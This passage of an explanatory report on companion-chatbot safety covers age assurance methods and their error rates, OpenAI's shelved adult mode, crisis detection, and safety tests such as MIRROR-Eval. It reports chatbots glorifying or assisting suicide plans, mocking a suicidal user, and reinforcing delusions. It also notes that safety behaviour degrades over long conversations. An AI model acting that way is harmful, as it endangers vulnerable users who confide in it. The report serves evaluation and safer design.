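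- It provides support that would be hard to replace to 50 of the teenagers and 160 of the adults. The first figure borrows the 5% of children in Common Sense Media's survey who would go to a chatbot first about their feelings. The second borrows the 16% of adults in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey whose only support was AI.
- Design changes prevent 30% of the serious harm and remove no support.
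- The restricted mode, which includes those changes, prevents 60% of the harm and removes support from 20% of the people who depend on it. This allows for users who leave because of the mode.
- After exclusion, 20% of each group move to an app that is twice as dangerous and find the same support there. The rest stop using companions, which removes both the harm and the support.
- One serious harm counts as much as ten people losing support.

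The score is the number of people who lose support plus ten times the number harmed, so lower is better. Doing nothing scores 200 for each group. If the operator excludes teenagers, for example, 200 of them move to an app that harms 4% of its users, or eight people. Another 40 lose support, so the score is 40 + 10 × 8 = 120.

| Option | Teenagers harmed | Teenagers losing support | Teenagers' score | Adults harmed | Adults losing support | Adults' score |
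|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design changes only | 14 | 0 | 140 | 14 | 0 | 140 |
| Restricted mode | 8 | 10 | **90** | 8 | 32 | **112** |
| Exclusion | 8 | 40 | 120 | 8 | 128 | 208 |

The restricted mode has the best score for both groups. Giving serious harm more weight would not change that, because exclusion and the restricted mode each leave eight people harmed.

For teenagers, the most important assumption is how many would move to the more dangerous app. If fewer than about 11% did, exclusion would be the better choice. At 5%, it would score 67.5. But if more than 100 of the 1,000 teenagers relied on the app, exclusion would score worse than the restricted mode even if nobody moved. The assumed 50 may well be too low, since people who use a companion app probably depend on chatbots more than children in general do.

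For the adults, exclusion is not the best option even if nobody moves to another app, because so many would lose their only support. A restricted mode is better than design changes alone if it removes support from 20% of those who depend on the app, but worse if it removes support from more than 37.5%. A mode built for teenagers, without romance or a lasting persona, could easily take support from that many adults.

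An operator that introduces a restriction in stages can estimate these figures by asking affected users what support they have lost and whether they now use another companion. It has to recruit teenagers for this survey before excluding them.

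## Telling minors from adults

A restricted mode for teenagers protects only the teenagers an operator can identify. Age checks can mistakenly give a minor the adult version of a chatbot or an adult the minors' version. More accurate methods generally require users to reveal more about themselves, though newer ones are designed to avoid this.

### Asking for a birthdate

The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth at sign-up. Because nobody checks the answer, users give up almost no privacy, but a child can get through by typing an earlier year. Few adults have a reason to claim to be 15, so an operator can usually believe a user who gives a minor's age, but an adult's age is much weaker evidence. According to AVPA (2026), a trade body for age-check companies, California's companion chatbot law requires extra protections when a company has "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor,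 and the user's own statement can provide that knowledge.

### Predicting age from behaviour

To predict users' ages, a developer typically trains a model on accounts whose owners' ages are known. The model learns which patterns distinguish minors from adults, then scores every other account on how likely its owner is to be a minor. The operator restricts accounts that score above a threshold. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals ChatGPT uses, including the account's age, the times of day it is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a user talks about.

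Estimating age from behaviour is convenient for users, who don't have to do anything, but the company has to analyse everyone's behaviour, including adults'. The estimates can also be wrong. A new account has little history, and a family account mixes several people's habits. A teacher preparing lessons may resemble a pupil, and a lonely 16-year-old who confides in a chatbot at 1 a.m. may resemble a lonely adult. Outsiders can't easily measure how often such mistakes happen, because the signals are private company data.

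### Estimating age from a face

Software can also estimate age from a live selfie, using a neural network trained on faces of known age. Even good estimates are off by two or three years on average, so letting in everyone who appears to be at least 18 would admit many 16- and 17-year-olds. To avoid this, the operator sets a higher "challenge age", such as 25. People who look at least that old pass, and everyone else must prove their age another way. The software doesn't need to identify the person, and the company can delete the photo immediately.

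Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, test this software for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They use about 11 million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. These are their results for four companies' algorithms on the immigration-office photos, as of August 2025:

| Company | 17-year-olds who pass at 25 | 17-year-olds who pass at 28 | Adults who need another check at 25 | Adults who need another check at 28 |
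|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Regula | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Yoti | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Viante | 37.3% | 9.5% | 3.6% | 10.5% |

Raising the challenge age catches more minors but inconveniences more adults, most of them young. The adult figures give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71. Seven of those 54 ages are below 25, so even perfect software would send 13% of adults to another check at a challenge age of 25. Viante's software sends far fewer because it overestimates many young adults' ages, but it also overestimates many 17-year-olds' ages. Chatbot users are probably younger than the population in this calculation, so an operator should expect a larger share of its adult users to need another check.

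Errors also depend on sex and birthplace. With Yoti's algorithm and a challenge age of 25, 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia passed, compared with 2% of boys born there. Yoti's technology is already widely used, including on TikTok and Instagram, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. Operators should therefore ask for error rates by group, because an overall rate can hide such gaps.

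Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and demographic gaps were falling among the latest algorithms in May 2026. Dermalog had the lowest rate of minors passing at a challenge age of 25, at 1.7%, give or take a percentage point. That rate may reflect a different mix of ages and photos, so it is not directly comparable with the figures for 17-year-olds.

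None of these tests cover disguises, make-up or attempts to fool the camera, such as holding up a photo of an adult. Many algorithms also did worse on webcam photos taken at the border than on office portraits, and they could do even worse on a selfie taken in a dark bedroom. How much privacy users lose depends mainly on where the analysis happens. The Swiss company Privately says its software can run entirely in the user's browser, so the photo never has to leave the device.

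### Checking an identity document

In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, and the company reads the date of birth and looks for signs of forgery. The company may also compare the document's photo with a live selfie, which makes a borrowed document harder to use. For people who have documents, this is usually more accurate than guessing age from a face or from behaviour. But a good forgery or an older sibling's licence may still work, and an adult can pass the check and then hand the account to a child.

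Identity documents reveal much more than age. OpenAI limits this exposure by using a separate company, Persona, which deletes the document or selfie within seven days. Users may cover the document's number before uploading it. OpenAI doesn't receive the images, but it can receive the user's date of birth, which is more than the yes-or-no answer some press reports described. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age after verification, which gives adults some privacy but means age prediction won't catch a child who takes over a verified account.

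### Using a signal from the phone or app store

An operating system or app store can store a user's age once and share it with many apps. A parent enters the child's age when setting up a phone, or an adult passes a check. When someone opens a chatbot app, the app requests an age range, such as 13 to 15, from the operating system and applies the matching rules. The "child flag" that Ambrose favours is a simple version of this. Apple is introducing age checks for iPhone and iPad users in the UK, according to Biometric Update.

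With an age signal from the device, an app does not need to learn the user's name or exact birthdate, and even a small developer could afford to use it. But the signal is only as accurate as the original age check, and it will be wrong when a child inherits a parent's old phone or a family shares a tablet. A website opened in a browser may not receive the signal at all, which is a serious gap because many small companion services run on the web. Relying on the signal also gives the companies that control phones more influence over who can use which services.

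### Proving age without revealing identity

Cryptography can show that someone is over 18 without disclosing a name or birthdate. An issuer that already knows the person's age, such as a government or a bank, puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. The phone can then use the credential to show that the person meets an age requirement.

A simple version relies on a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. It works like this for a 25-year-old:

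1. The issuer creates a random secret, hashes it 25 times and signs the result. It gives the user both the secret and the signed result.
2. To prove an age of at least 18, the user's phone hashes the secret 7 times and sends the outcome to the chatbot's operator with the signed result.
3. The operator hashes that outcome 18 more times and checks that it matches the signed result.

A 17-year-old's signed result is only 17 steps from the secret, so the phone would have to reverse the hash function to find a number 18 steps before it. If the check succeeds, the operator learns that the user is at least 18, but not their exact age.

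In this version, the signed result is the same each time, so companies could compare records and recognise the same user, and anyone who copied the result could reuse it. More advanced "zero-knowledge" proofs prevent companies from matching records this way by showing that a valid signature exists without revealing it. To prevent reuse, the operator can send a one-time number that the phone has to include in its answer.

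This kind of proof doesn't show who is holding the phone. Strong anonymity also makes it harder to notice when one adult's credential has unlocked accounts for a whole class. If the user pays by card or signs up with a work email address, the operator already knows who they are.

### How OpenAI's adult mode stalled

OpenAI's plan to offer erotica to adults depended on keeping minors out. In October 2025, soon after Altman announced the plan, the company told Fortune (2025) that it was building an age prediction system. ChatGPT would default to the under-18 version when it was not confident of a user's age, and adults would have ways to prove theirs. OpenAI first scheduled the planned "adult mode" for December 2025, then moved it to early 2026.

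In January 2026, OpenAI briefed its outside council on wellbeing and AI about its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. The council's members unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. They argued that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would inevitably get access. On January 20, OpenAI announced that it was rolling out age prediction.

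The Journal also found that the system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The period is unspecified, so 12% may not be the current rate.

Age detection has also mistaken adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying subscribers who were placed in the teenage version. They could restore their access through Persona with a selfie or an identity document, but some objected to that too. One wrote that if OpenAI asked for a selfie, "I'll cancel my subscription and delete my account". These complaints don't establish how often adults are misclassified.

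OpenAI postponed the adult mode again in early March, saying in a statement quoted by Futurism that it wanted to focus on higher priorities and that "getting the experience right will take more time". Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. Age errors were only one reason for the decision. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), engineers struggled to filter out illegal sexual scenarios, and investors doubted that the feature was worth the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

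The Next Web gives the error rate as roughly one in ten users, while Engadget and The Decoder give it as 12% of minors, which is a different measure. An error rate of 10% across all users could consist mostly of adults placed in the teenage version, which would annoy them but would not expose any child to erotica. An operator that reports a single "accuracy" figure hides the most important distinction, between adults treated as minors and minors treated as adults.

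OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, published on August 18, 2026, says that OpenAI automatically places users in a teenage version if they state an age of 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. The adult mode that age prediction was supposed to make possible still had no launch date on September 6, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT continued to restrict requests for erotica.

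### What the error rates mean at ChatGPT's size

About 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, according to the Journal. If OpenAI's system misses 12% of them, 12 million minors are treated as adults and 88 million get the teenage version. Suppose there are also 900 million adult users and the system wrongly flags 5% of them as minors. Then 45 million adults also get the teenage version, and they make up about a third of its users. The share is high because adults outnumber minors nine to one in this example.

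OpenAI could catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but that would also flag more adults. The table below shows the trade-off under a simple model in which minors' and adults' scores form bell curves of equal width. The centers of the curves are 2.8 standard deviations apart, as implied by a 12% miss rate and a 5% false-flag rate.

| Minors missed | Adults flagged | Minors treated as adults | Adults restricted | Adults' share of the teenage version |
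|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6% | 25 million | 14 million | 16% |
| 12% | 5% | 12 million | 45 million | 34% |
| 5% | 12% | 5 million | 108 million | 53% |
| 2% | 22% | 2 million | 200 million | 67% |

As the miss rate falls, more adults lose full access for each additional minor caught. Reducing the share of minors missed from 25% to 12% restricts about 2 more adults for each additional minor caught. Reducing it from 12% to 5% restricts 9, and reducing it from 5% to 2% restricts about 31. Only better signals, such as a reliable age range from the user's phone, can reduce both the number of minors missed and the number of adults restricted.

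Being misclassified as a minor is a bigger problem for some adults than for others. ChatGPT's teenage version may limit romantic role-play, and OpenAI warns that a new age prediction can move an account to that version after years of adult use. A mistaken switch could suddenly end an adult's romantic relationship with ChatGPT, while someone who uses it only for recipes may never notice.

### Protecting everyone or only those flagged

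An operator can give everyone the restricted version until they prove they are adults, or it can restrict only the people its system flags as minors. To compare these policies, suppose that 60% of restricted adults can and will prove their age, and that 2% of restricted minors fool the check. Both rates are invented. As before, the system misses 12% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults.

| | Protect everyone until age is shown | Restrict only those flagged |
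|---|---|---|
| Adults who prove their age | 540 million | 27 million |
| Adults who stay restricted | 360 million | 18 million |
| Minors who get the adult version | 2 million | 14 million |

The first policy keeps about 12 million more minors out of the adult version, but it leaves 342 million more adults restricted, or about 29 for each additional minor kept out. It also requires hundreds of millions of selfies or documents. That would be hard to justify for a general-purpose chatbot if the adult version is reasonably safe. It could be easier to justify for a companion app where most users are teenagers, because far fewer adults would have to prove their age.

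OpenAI's stated policy falls between the two, because it uses the safer version when a user's estimated age is uncertain. The number of adults affected depends on the confidence threshold, and the policy does not protect minors whom the system classifies as adults with high confidence.

Operators can restrict ordinary conversation only for users flagged as likely minors, and require proof of age from anyone who wants erotica. Most adults would then never need to show a document. A 12% miss rate would also be much less serious, since a missed minor would get the ordinary adult version but not the erotica. The same age prediction system can therefore be accurate enough to decide who gets extra protections but not who gets sexual content. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's plan relied on prediction instead of firm identity checks, which helps explain why the error rate was such a problem.

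### Adults who cannot or will not prove their age

Some adults have no passport or driving licence, or can't get to theirs. They may be poor, homeless, new to the country, or living with an abusive partner who keeps their papers. Facial age estimation helps a 50-year-old without documents but does little for a 19-year-old, because at a challenge age of 25 most people that young need a second check, usually of a document. In Italy, OpenAI's process may require both a selfie and a document, so anyone lacking either could fail.

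Operators can reduce this problem by accepting several kinds of evidence, such as a bank's confirmation that a customer is an adult. They should also let people who have no such evidence appeal to a human reviewer. OpenAI promised in January that wrongly restricted adults would always have "a fast, simple way" to regain access. But according to its current help page, adults whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version can verify their age at any time, while others have to check whether their account offers the option.

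Other adults have documents but don't want to connect them to conversations about sex, illness or suicidal thoughts. Their concern is reasonable, particularly on small sites like Seewa AI, whose founder could read users' chats. A separate age-check company helps, as long as it never learns what the user talks about and the operator never receives the document. A cryptographic proof or a selfie analysed on the user's device protects users better. The operator should also keep only what it needs, usually a record that the user is over 18 rather than a date of birth.

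Even with these protections, some adults will refuse an age check and stay in the restricted version. They lose fairly little if that version excludes only sexual content and manipulative design. But if it also blocks conversations about grief or a painful relationship, it takes support away from people who may have chosen a chatbot because they could stay anonymous. Operators should make comfort and crisis help available without an age check.

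## Recognising and answering a user in crisis

An age check can't reveal whether someone is suicidal, so operators need a crisis procedure that works for users of any age. Some US laws on companion chatbots now require one. A good procedure has six steps:

1. **Detect.** Look for signs of danger across the whole conversation, not only in the latest message.
2. **Judge severity.** Ask the user directly about suicidal thoughts, then find out whether they have a plan and how soon they might act.
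3. **Reply.** Acknowledge the distress without endorsing suicide, and withhold anything that would help the user act on it.
4. **Refer.** Offer one or two sources of help that are available where the user lives, and ask what might stop them from using these.
5. **Bring in a person.** Encourage the user to contact someone they trust. In serious cases, have a trained reviewer decide whether to alert a contact the user has chosen.
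6. **Follow up.** Ask how the user is doing later in the conversation, and again when they return.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) presents a guide, developed with clinicians, for scoring chatbots' crisis replies. The guide covers most of these steps. A chatbot loses marks for failing to ask about suicide or for asking in a way that invites a "no", such as "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" It loses fewer marks for overreacting, for example by repeating safety questions when nothing has changed or giving the user a long list of resources.

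### Why ideation and planning need different replies

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* draws on theories of suicide that treat the move from thinking about suicide to planning it as a change in kind that calls for a different response. Someone with suicidal thoughts but no plan usually has time to talk, but someone with a plan may have very little, so their safety over the next few hours comes first.

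| What the user discloses | Reply | Referral | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, no plan | Listen, ask what has happened, and check whether the thoughts are getting stronger | Mention a hotline or clinician as part of the conversation | Suggest talking to someone they trust |
| A method, means or time | Keep it short, ask whether they are safe now, stop any role-play, and encourage them to move away from anything they might use | Urge them to contact a hotline now, or emergency services if they can't stay safe | Encourage them to have someone with them, and send the case to a reviewer |
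| Intent to act now | Talk only about staying safe for the next few minutes | Give the emergency number first | Urge them to go to another person immediately, and request urgent review |

Confusing the stages harms users. If a chatbot answers a passing dark thought with an emergency message, the user may learn to say less next time, and if it responds to a plan with only sympathy, it wastes time when the user could be getting help. If the stage is unclear, the chatbot should ask.

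### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that parts of ChatGPT's safety training can weaken as a conversation gets longer. The chatbot may recommend a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later answer a request it should have refused.

A long conversation would be riskier even without this weakening, because it gives the chatbot more chances to fail. If 99% of a chatbot's replies to a suicidal user are safe and its errors are independent, it has an 82% chance of getting through 20 replies without a dangerous one, but only a 37% chance of getting through 100. Belli and colleagues add that a reply that is safe by itself can become harmful through repetition. For example, a chatbot might sympathise with someone's hopelessness fifty times without ever asking whether they are in danger.

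Warning signs can also be scattered across conversations, so OpenAI now keeps temporary safety notes. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, its updates increased safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. The company gives no starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A chatbot should therefore use an old note as a reason to ask a question rather than assume the user is suicidal.

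### How eight chatbots responded in MIRROR-Eval

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* presents MIRROR-Eval, the most direct comparison of companion apps and general-purpose chatbots. Researchers from a Singapore government agency and the research organisation FAR.AI ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played six people: a 13-year-old girl, a 17-year-old boy, a 19-year-old man, a 26-year-old woman, a 42-year-old man and a 68-year-old widow. It played two versions of each person, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan.

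The researchers ran each version ten times on each of eight product configurations, using the same public interfaces as ordinary users. Three of these were Character.AI characters: a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader. They then used another language model, GPT-5.4, to check every chatbot reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating hopeless beliefs, and seven protective ones, such as encouraging contact with other people.

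| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours | Conversations in which the chatbot fully recognised the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85.0% to 92.5% | 44% to 58%, including Replika |
| Replika | 76.7% | Within the range above |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 88.3% |

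Recognising a crisis did not ensure a safe reply. Grok recognised the risk nearly as often as Claude but was about eight times as likely to produce five or more harmful behaviours. Character.AI's therapist character had the worst rate, at 92.5%. In one conversation it recognised a man's suicidal thoughts and then mocked him. An operator that measures only how often its detector works would miss such failures.

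Companion apps also rarely told people where to get help. When the simulated user had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the apps gave a crisis referral in 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. When the user had a plan, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%. The apps were often warm, and when the user had no plan, they listened without judgment about 60% as often as the general-purpose chatbots. Operators could add a reliable referral without removing that warmth.

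The companion apps became more dangerous when the user had a plan. Replika's average rose from 6 harmful behaviours per conversation to 18, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. In one conversation, the simulated widow said she was about to end her life, and Replika answered as if she were going to bed. A chatbot must check for a crisis before it accepts a goodbye, even though accepting one without argument is normally good design.

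The count of harmful behaviours weights all failures equally, regardless of severity. About three-quarters of GPT-5.5's harmful behaviours involved displacing human connection, which is much less serious than encouraging suicide. Companion apps, however, often failed in the most serious ways. In 170 of their 240 conversations with a user who had a suicide plan, the app glorified or normalised suicide, helped the plan along, or gave dangerous information.

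These percentages do not measure failure rates among real users, because the users were simulated and each product faced only 12 scripted situations, all set in Singapore. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours but did not check the AI judge's decisions against the transcripts. The judge is an OpenAI model and might favour OpenAI's products, although Claude had fewer harmful conversations than GPT-5.5. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the companion apps is probably too wide for such bias to explain. The results describe the products as they were between May and July 2026, and companies update them without notice.

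Every simulated user in MIRROR-Eval was suicidal, so the test can't measure false alarms. It wouldn't penalise a chatbot that recommended a hotline to every user, whether or not they were in crisis.

### What other crisis tests add

Ten of VERA-MH's 100 simulated users have no suicidal thoughts, and the other 90 are split evenly between low, medium and high risk. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations of up to 30 turns with each user. An AI judge then answers up to 35 short questions about each conversation, in order of severity. Developers can therefore see which failure lowered the chatbot's rating, which is more useful than a single score. Testing one company's model costs about $220.

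However, VERA-MH tests only the text that a model produces. It doesn't cover pop-up hotline messages or human review, which might make a finished product safer, and it usually leaves out the personas that can make an app more dangerous. Each conversation also starts from scratch, so the test can't show whether a chatbot remembers warning signs from earlier conversations.

VERA-MH's judge has better human validation than MIRROR-Eval's. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations from an earlier version of the test, three to each conversation. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the AI judge scored 0.81 with their consensus. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, so a check by outsiders would be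 valuable. The clinicians gave mixed ratings of how realistic the simulated users seemed.

*Between Help and Harm* (2025), which appeared in a medical journal in June 2026, covers a wider range of problems. A language model first sorts a user's message into one of six categories of mental health crisis. An AI judge then scores the chatbot's reply against a protocol that experts wrote for that category. Replies lose marks if they lack local resources or follow-up, even when they are kind and suggest professional help. Because the test scores replies to individual messages, it can cover many situations with little effort but will miss failures that develop over a long conversation.

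An operator could use VERA-MH when choosing a model, then run a test like MIRROR-Eval on the finished app, using the app's most popular characters. The operator should add harmless conversations to the test, such as a novelist discussing a character's death, and some conversations that run to hundreds of messages. MIRROR-Eval's conversations last 20 turns, far shorter than the months of conversation alleged in the Raine case.

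### Answering delusions and mania

Someone with a delusion may not ask for help, because the belief can feel like a discovery instead of a symptom. The main danger is that the chatbot agrees with the delusion. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested language models in 12-turn scenarios and found that all of them tended to reinforce delusions. The New York Times reported that some ChatGPT users were caught up in such conversations for weeks or months. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

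OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about half the rate for suicidal planning or intent. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 replied as desired in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about mental health, up from 27% for the previous version. An automated system scored those replies. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesired replies.

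A good reply takes the person's fear seriously without accepting the belief behind it. In OpenAI's example, a user thinks that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the user's fear and says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a doctor or trusted friend. The reply ends by asking which part feels most frightening, which could draw the user back into the belief. Asking whether they have slept and whether anyone is with them would probably be safer.

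Mania can look like confidence. OpenAI describes someone who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock. If a chatbot treats this as a fun idea, it could encourage a fatal drive. It should instead warn that driving without sleep is dangerous and urge the person to rest before doing anything else.

To judge how severe a user's delusion is, operators should look for lost sleep, intense fear and plans to act on the belief, because an odd belief alone is not an emergency. They should also prevent persistent memory from storing the delusion as a fact about the user's life. Otherwise, the chatbot may begin the next conversation by confirming it.

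### What false alarms mean with a billion users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still relied on that estimate in September 2026. In a service with a billion weekly users, 0.15% is 1.5 million people. Suppose a detector catches 95% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

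| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million people at risk | 1,425,000 | 75,000 |
| 998.5 million others | 9,985,000 | 988,515,000 |

The detector flags 11.4 million people a week, and only about one in eight of those flags is correct. That share would be smaller if it checked single messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent, so with the same accuracy, about one in 22 flags would be correct.

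If every flag triggered a lockout, the operator would shut out nearly ten million people a week who had shown no sign of planning suicide. Many would be novelists, nurses, bereaved relatives and others who write about suicide for other reasons. A direct question from the chatbot takes these people a few seconds to answer and helps to distinguish them from those in danger.

Having people review every flag isn't realistic either. At ten minutes per flag, it would take nearly 48,000 people working 40 hours a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages.

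A second, stricter filter would help reviewers. If it kept 80% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones, they would have 1.34 million cases a week, and about 85% would be correct. But the two filters together would miss 360,000 people at risk, so anyone flagged by only the first filter should still get the chatbot's question and referral. The real results would probably be worse, since a realistic short story about suicide could trigger both filters.

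Automatic calls to police are even harder to justify, because most people who are planning suicide will not attempt it that week. Belli and colleagues cite about 48,000 suicides and 2.2 million attempts a year in the United States. At those rates, a billion people would make about 124,000 attempts a week, and about 2,700 people would die. Even if every attempt came from the 1.5 million users at risk, only about one in 12 of them would attempt suicide that week, as would fewer than one in 90 of the 11.4 million people flagged.

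In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to police, to respect users' privacy. It does notify police when human reviewers find an imminent and credible threat to someone else, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). This difference is defensible because the potential victim of an attack has not agreed to the risk and may not know about it. An operator should consider contacting emergency services about a suicidal user only when a trained reviewer believes that an attempt is under way or about to begin and the user can't or won't call. The operator would also need to know where the user is.

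### Ending the conversation or staying in it

The best argument for ending a conversation is that the chatbot may make the crisis worse. MIRROR-Eval's results make this a serious concern for companion apps. Ending the chat stops the chatbot from encouraging the person to die, and it may prompt them to call a hotline.

Being locked out of a chatbot during a crisis can feel like rejection, especially to someone with no other support. They may move to an app with weaker safeguards, or return later and hide the suicidal thoughts that triggered the lockout. The operator would then find it harder to detect the next crisis.

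Lockouts can also come too late and fail to make the conversation safer. In one MIRROR-Eval conversation, Character.AI's content filter triggered only after 18 turns in which the user had discussed a plan. The conversation resumed on the next turn, and the character went on as before.

A better option is to end the role-play but keep the conversation open. The operator can replace the character with an assistant that speaks plainly and has passed crisis tests, and explain the change: "I'm stepping out of the story because I'm worried about you." OpenAI already moves sensitive conversations from some models to safer ones. The assistant should keep talking for as long as the person wants, while encouraging them to contact a human. It should still refuse dangerous requests, however often the user repeats them.

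If an operator has no model that can handle a crisis safely, it should pause the chat and show a page with local sources of help. That is better than leaving a suicidal person with a character that might encourage suicide. But the operator should still fix the product quickly and not let the pause become a permanent ban.

### Alerting someone the user trusts

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. She died by suicide. An alert might have given her family a chance to help. But if she had expected ChatGPT to alert them, she might not have confided in it either.

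Asking for consent in advance reduces this conflict. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name one other adult, who has a week to accept the role. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and OpenAI aims for this to take less than an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message, without chat details, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in.

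An hour is a long time if someone intends to act immediately, so the alert can't replace a hotline or emergency call. The feature also does nothing for people who never set it up, and NPR reports that setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis. Operators could offer it during sign-up or in an ordinary conversation, when the user is calm. Alerts can fail even when switched on, as Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

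A controlling partner may pressure a user into choosing them as the contact, or a friend may become abusive after accepting the role. The abuser would then learn from an alert that the user has been talking about self-harm, even if it included no chat details. ChatGPT warns the user before alerting the contact, which gives some protection because users can remove a contact at any time. But someone determined to die can also remove the contact to prevent the alert. That risk is worth accepting for adults, since an alert they can't stop would discourage many of them from choosing a contact.

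Operators can reduce the danger further by asking the user "Is this person safe for you to talk to?" before sending an alert. Reviewers should also check the conversation for signs that the contact is violent or controlling, and hold the alert if they find any. The chatbot can then help the user think of someone else to contact or direct them to a domestic abuse service.

Parental controls usually link a child's account to a parent, so the child may not have chosen who receives the alert. If the child describes abuse by that parent, the operator should hold the alert and have a reviewer consider whether to contact child protection services.

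### After the crisis

When the user returns, the chatbot should ask once how they are and whether the help it suggested was useful. If a hotline kept them waiting or a friend didn't answer, the chatbot can help them find another option. It should ask inside the app, unless the user has agreed to receive messages, because a notification about suicide could appear on a shared screen.

The operator should restore role-play and other suspended features once the danger has passed, and tell the user when to expect this. It should also delete its safety notes after a fixed period, so that the chatbot does not keep asking the user safety questions about a crisis months later.

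## Building and testing a restricted mode for teenagers

A restricted mode lets teenagers keep some uses of a chatbot, but it protects them only if its safeguards work in practice. The best-documented example is ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026. It is a set of instructions, content filters and interface features rather than a separate model, and OpenAI switches it on for accounts it believes belong to teenagers.

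The rules for the chatbot's behaviour are in the under-18 part of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. OpenAI introduced that part in December 2025 and updated it for the launch. With users under 18, ChatGPT should not:

- call itself the user's friend unprompted, or suggest that it has feelings for the user
- use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence
- claim to be conscious, or imply that it has a body
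- take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if nothing in it is graphic
- help the user hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver.

Common Sense Media's testing arm checked ChatGPT against these rules before and after the launch. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between July 13 and August 17 and half between August 25 and September 28. Most of the accounts they used had a stated age between 13 and 17, and some were linked to a parent's account. Testers ran the same 390 mental health prompts in both periods. Three psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of these called for a crisis referral.

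The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the safeguards work. Missed crisis referrals were enough to produce the lowest mark for safety, as the rating is not an average. The individual results are therefore more useful than the rating to someone designing a similar mode.

Some teenagers may never get the restricted mode. Testers posed as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days about middle school, puberty and summer camp. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but none of the accounts switched to the teenage version. This small, scripted test can't show how many real teenagers age prediction misses. But when a user says they are 13, the operator doesn't need to rely on prediction. It could ask the user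 to confirm their age, apply the teenage version if they do, and let an adult who was joking reverse the change through an age check.

### Romance and role-play

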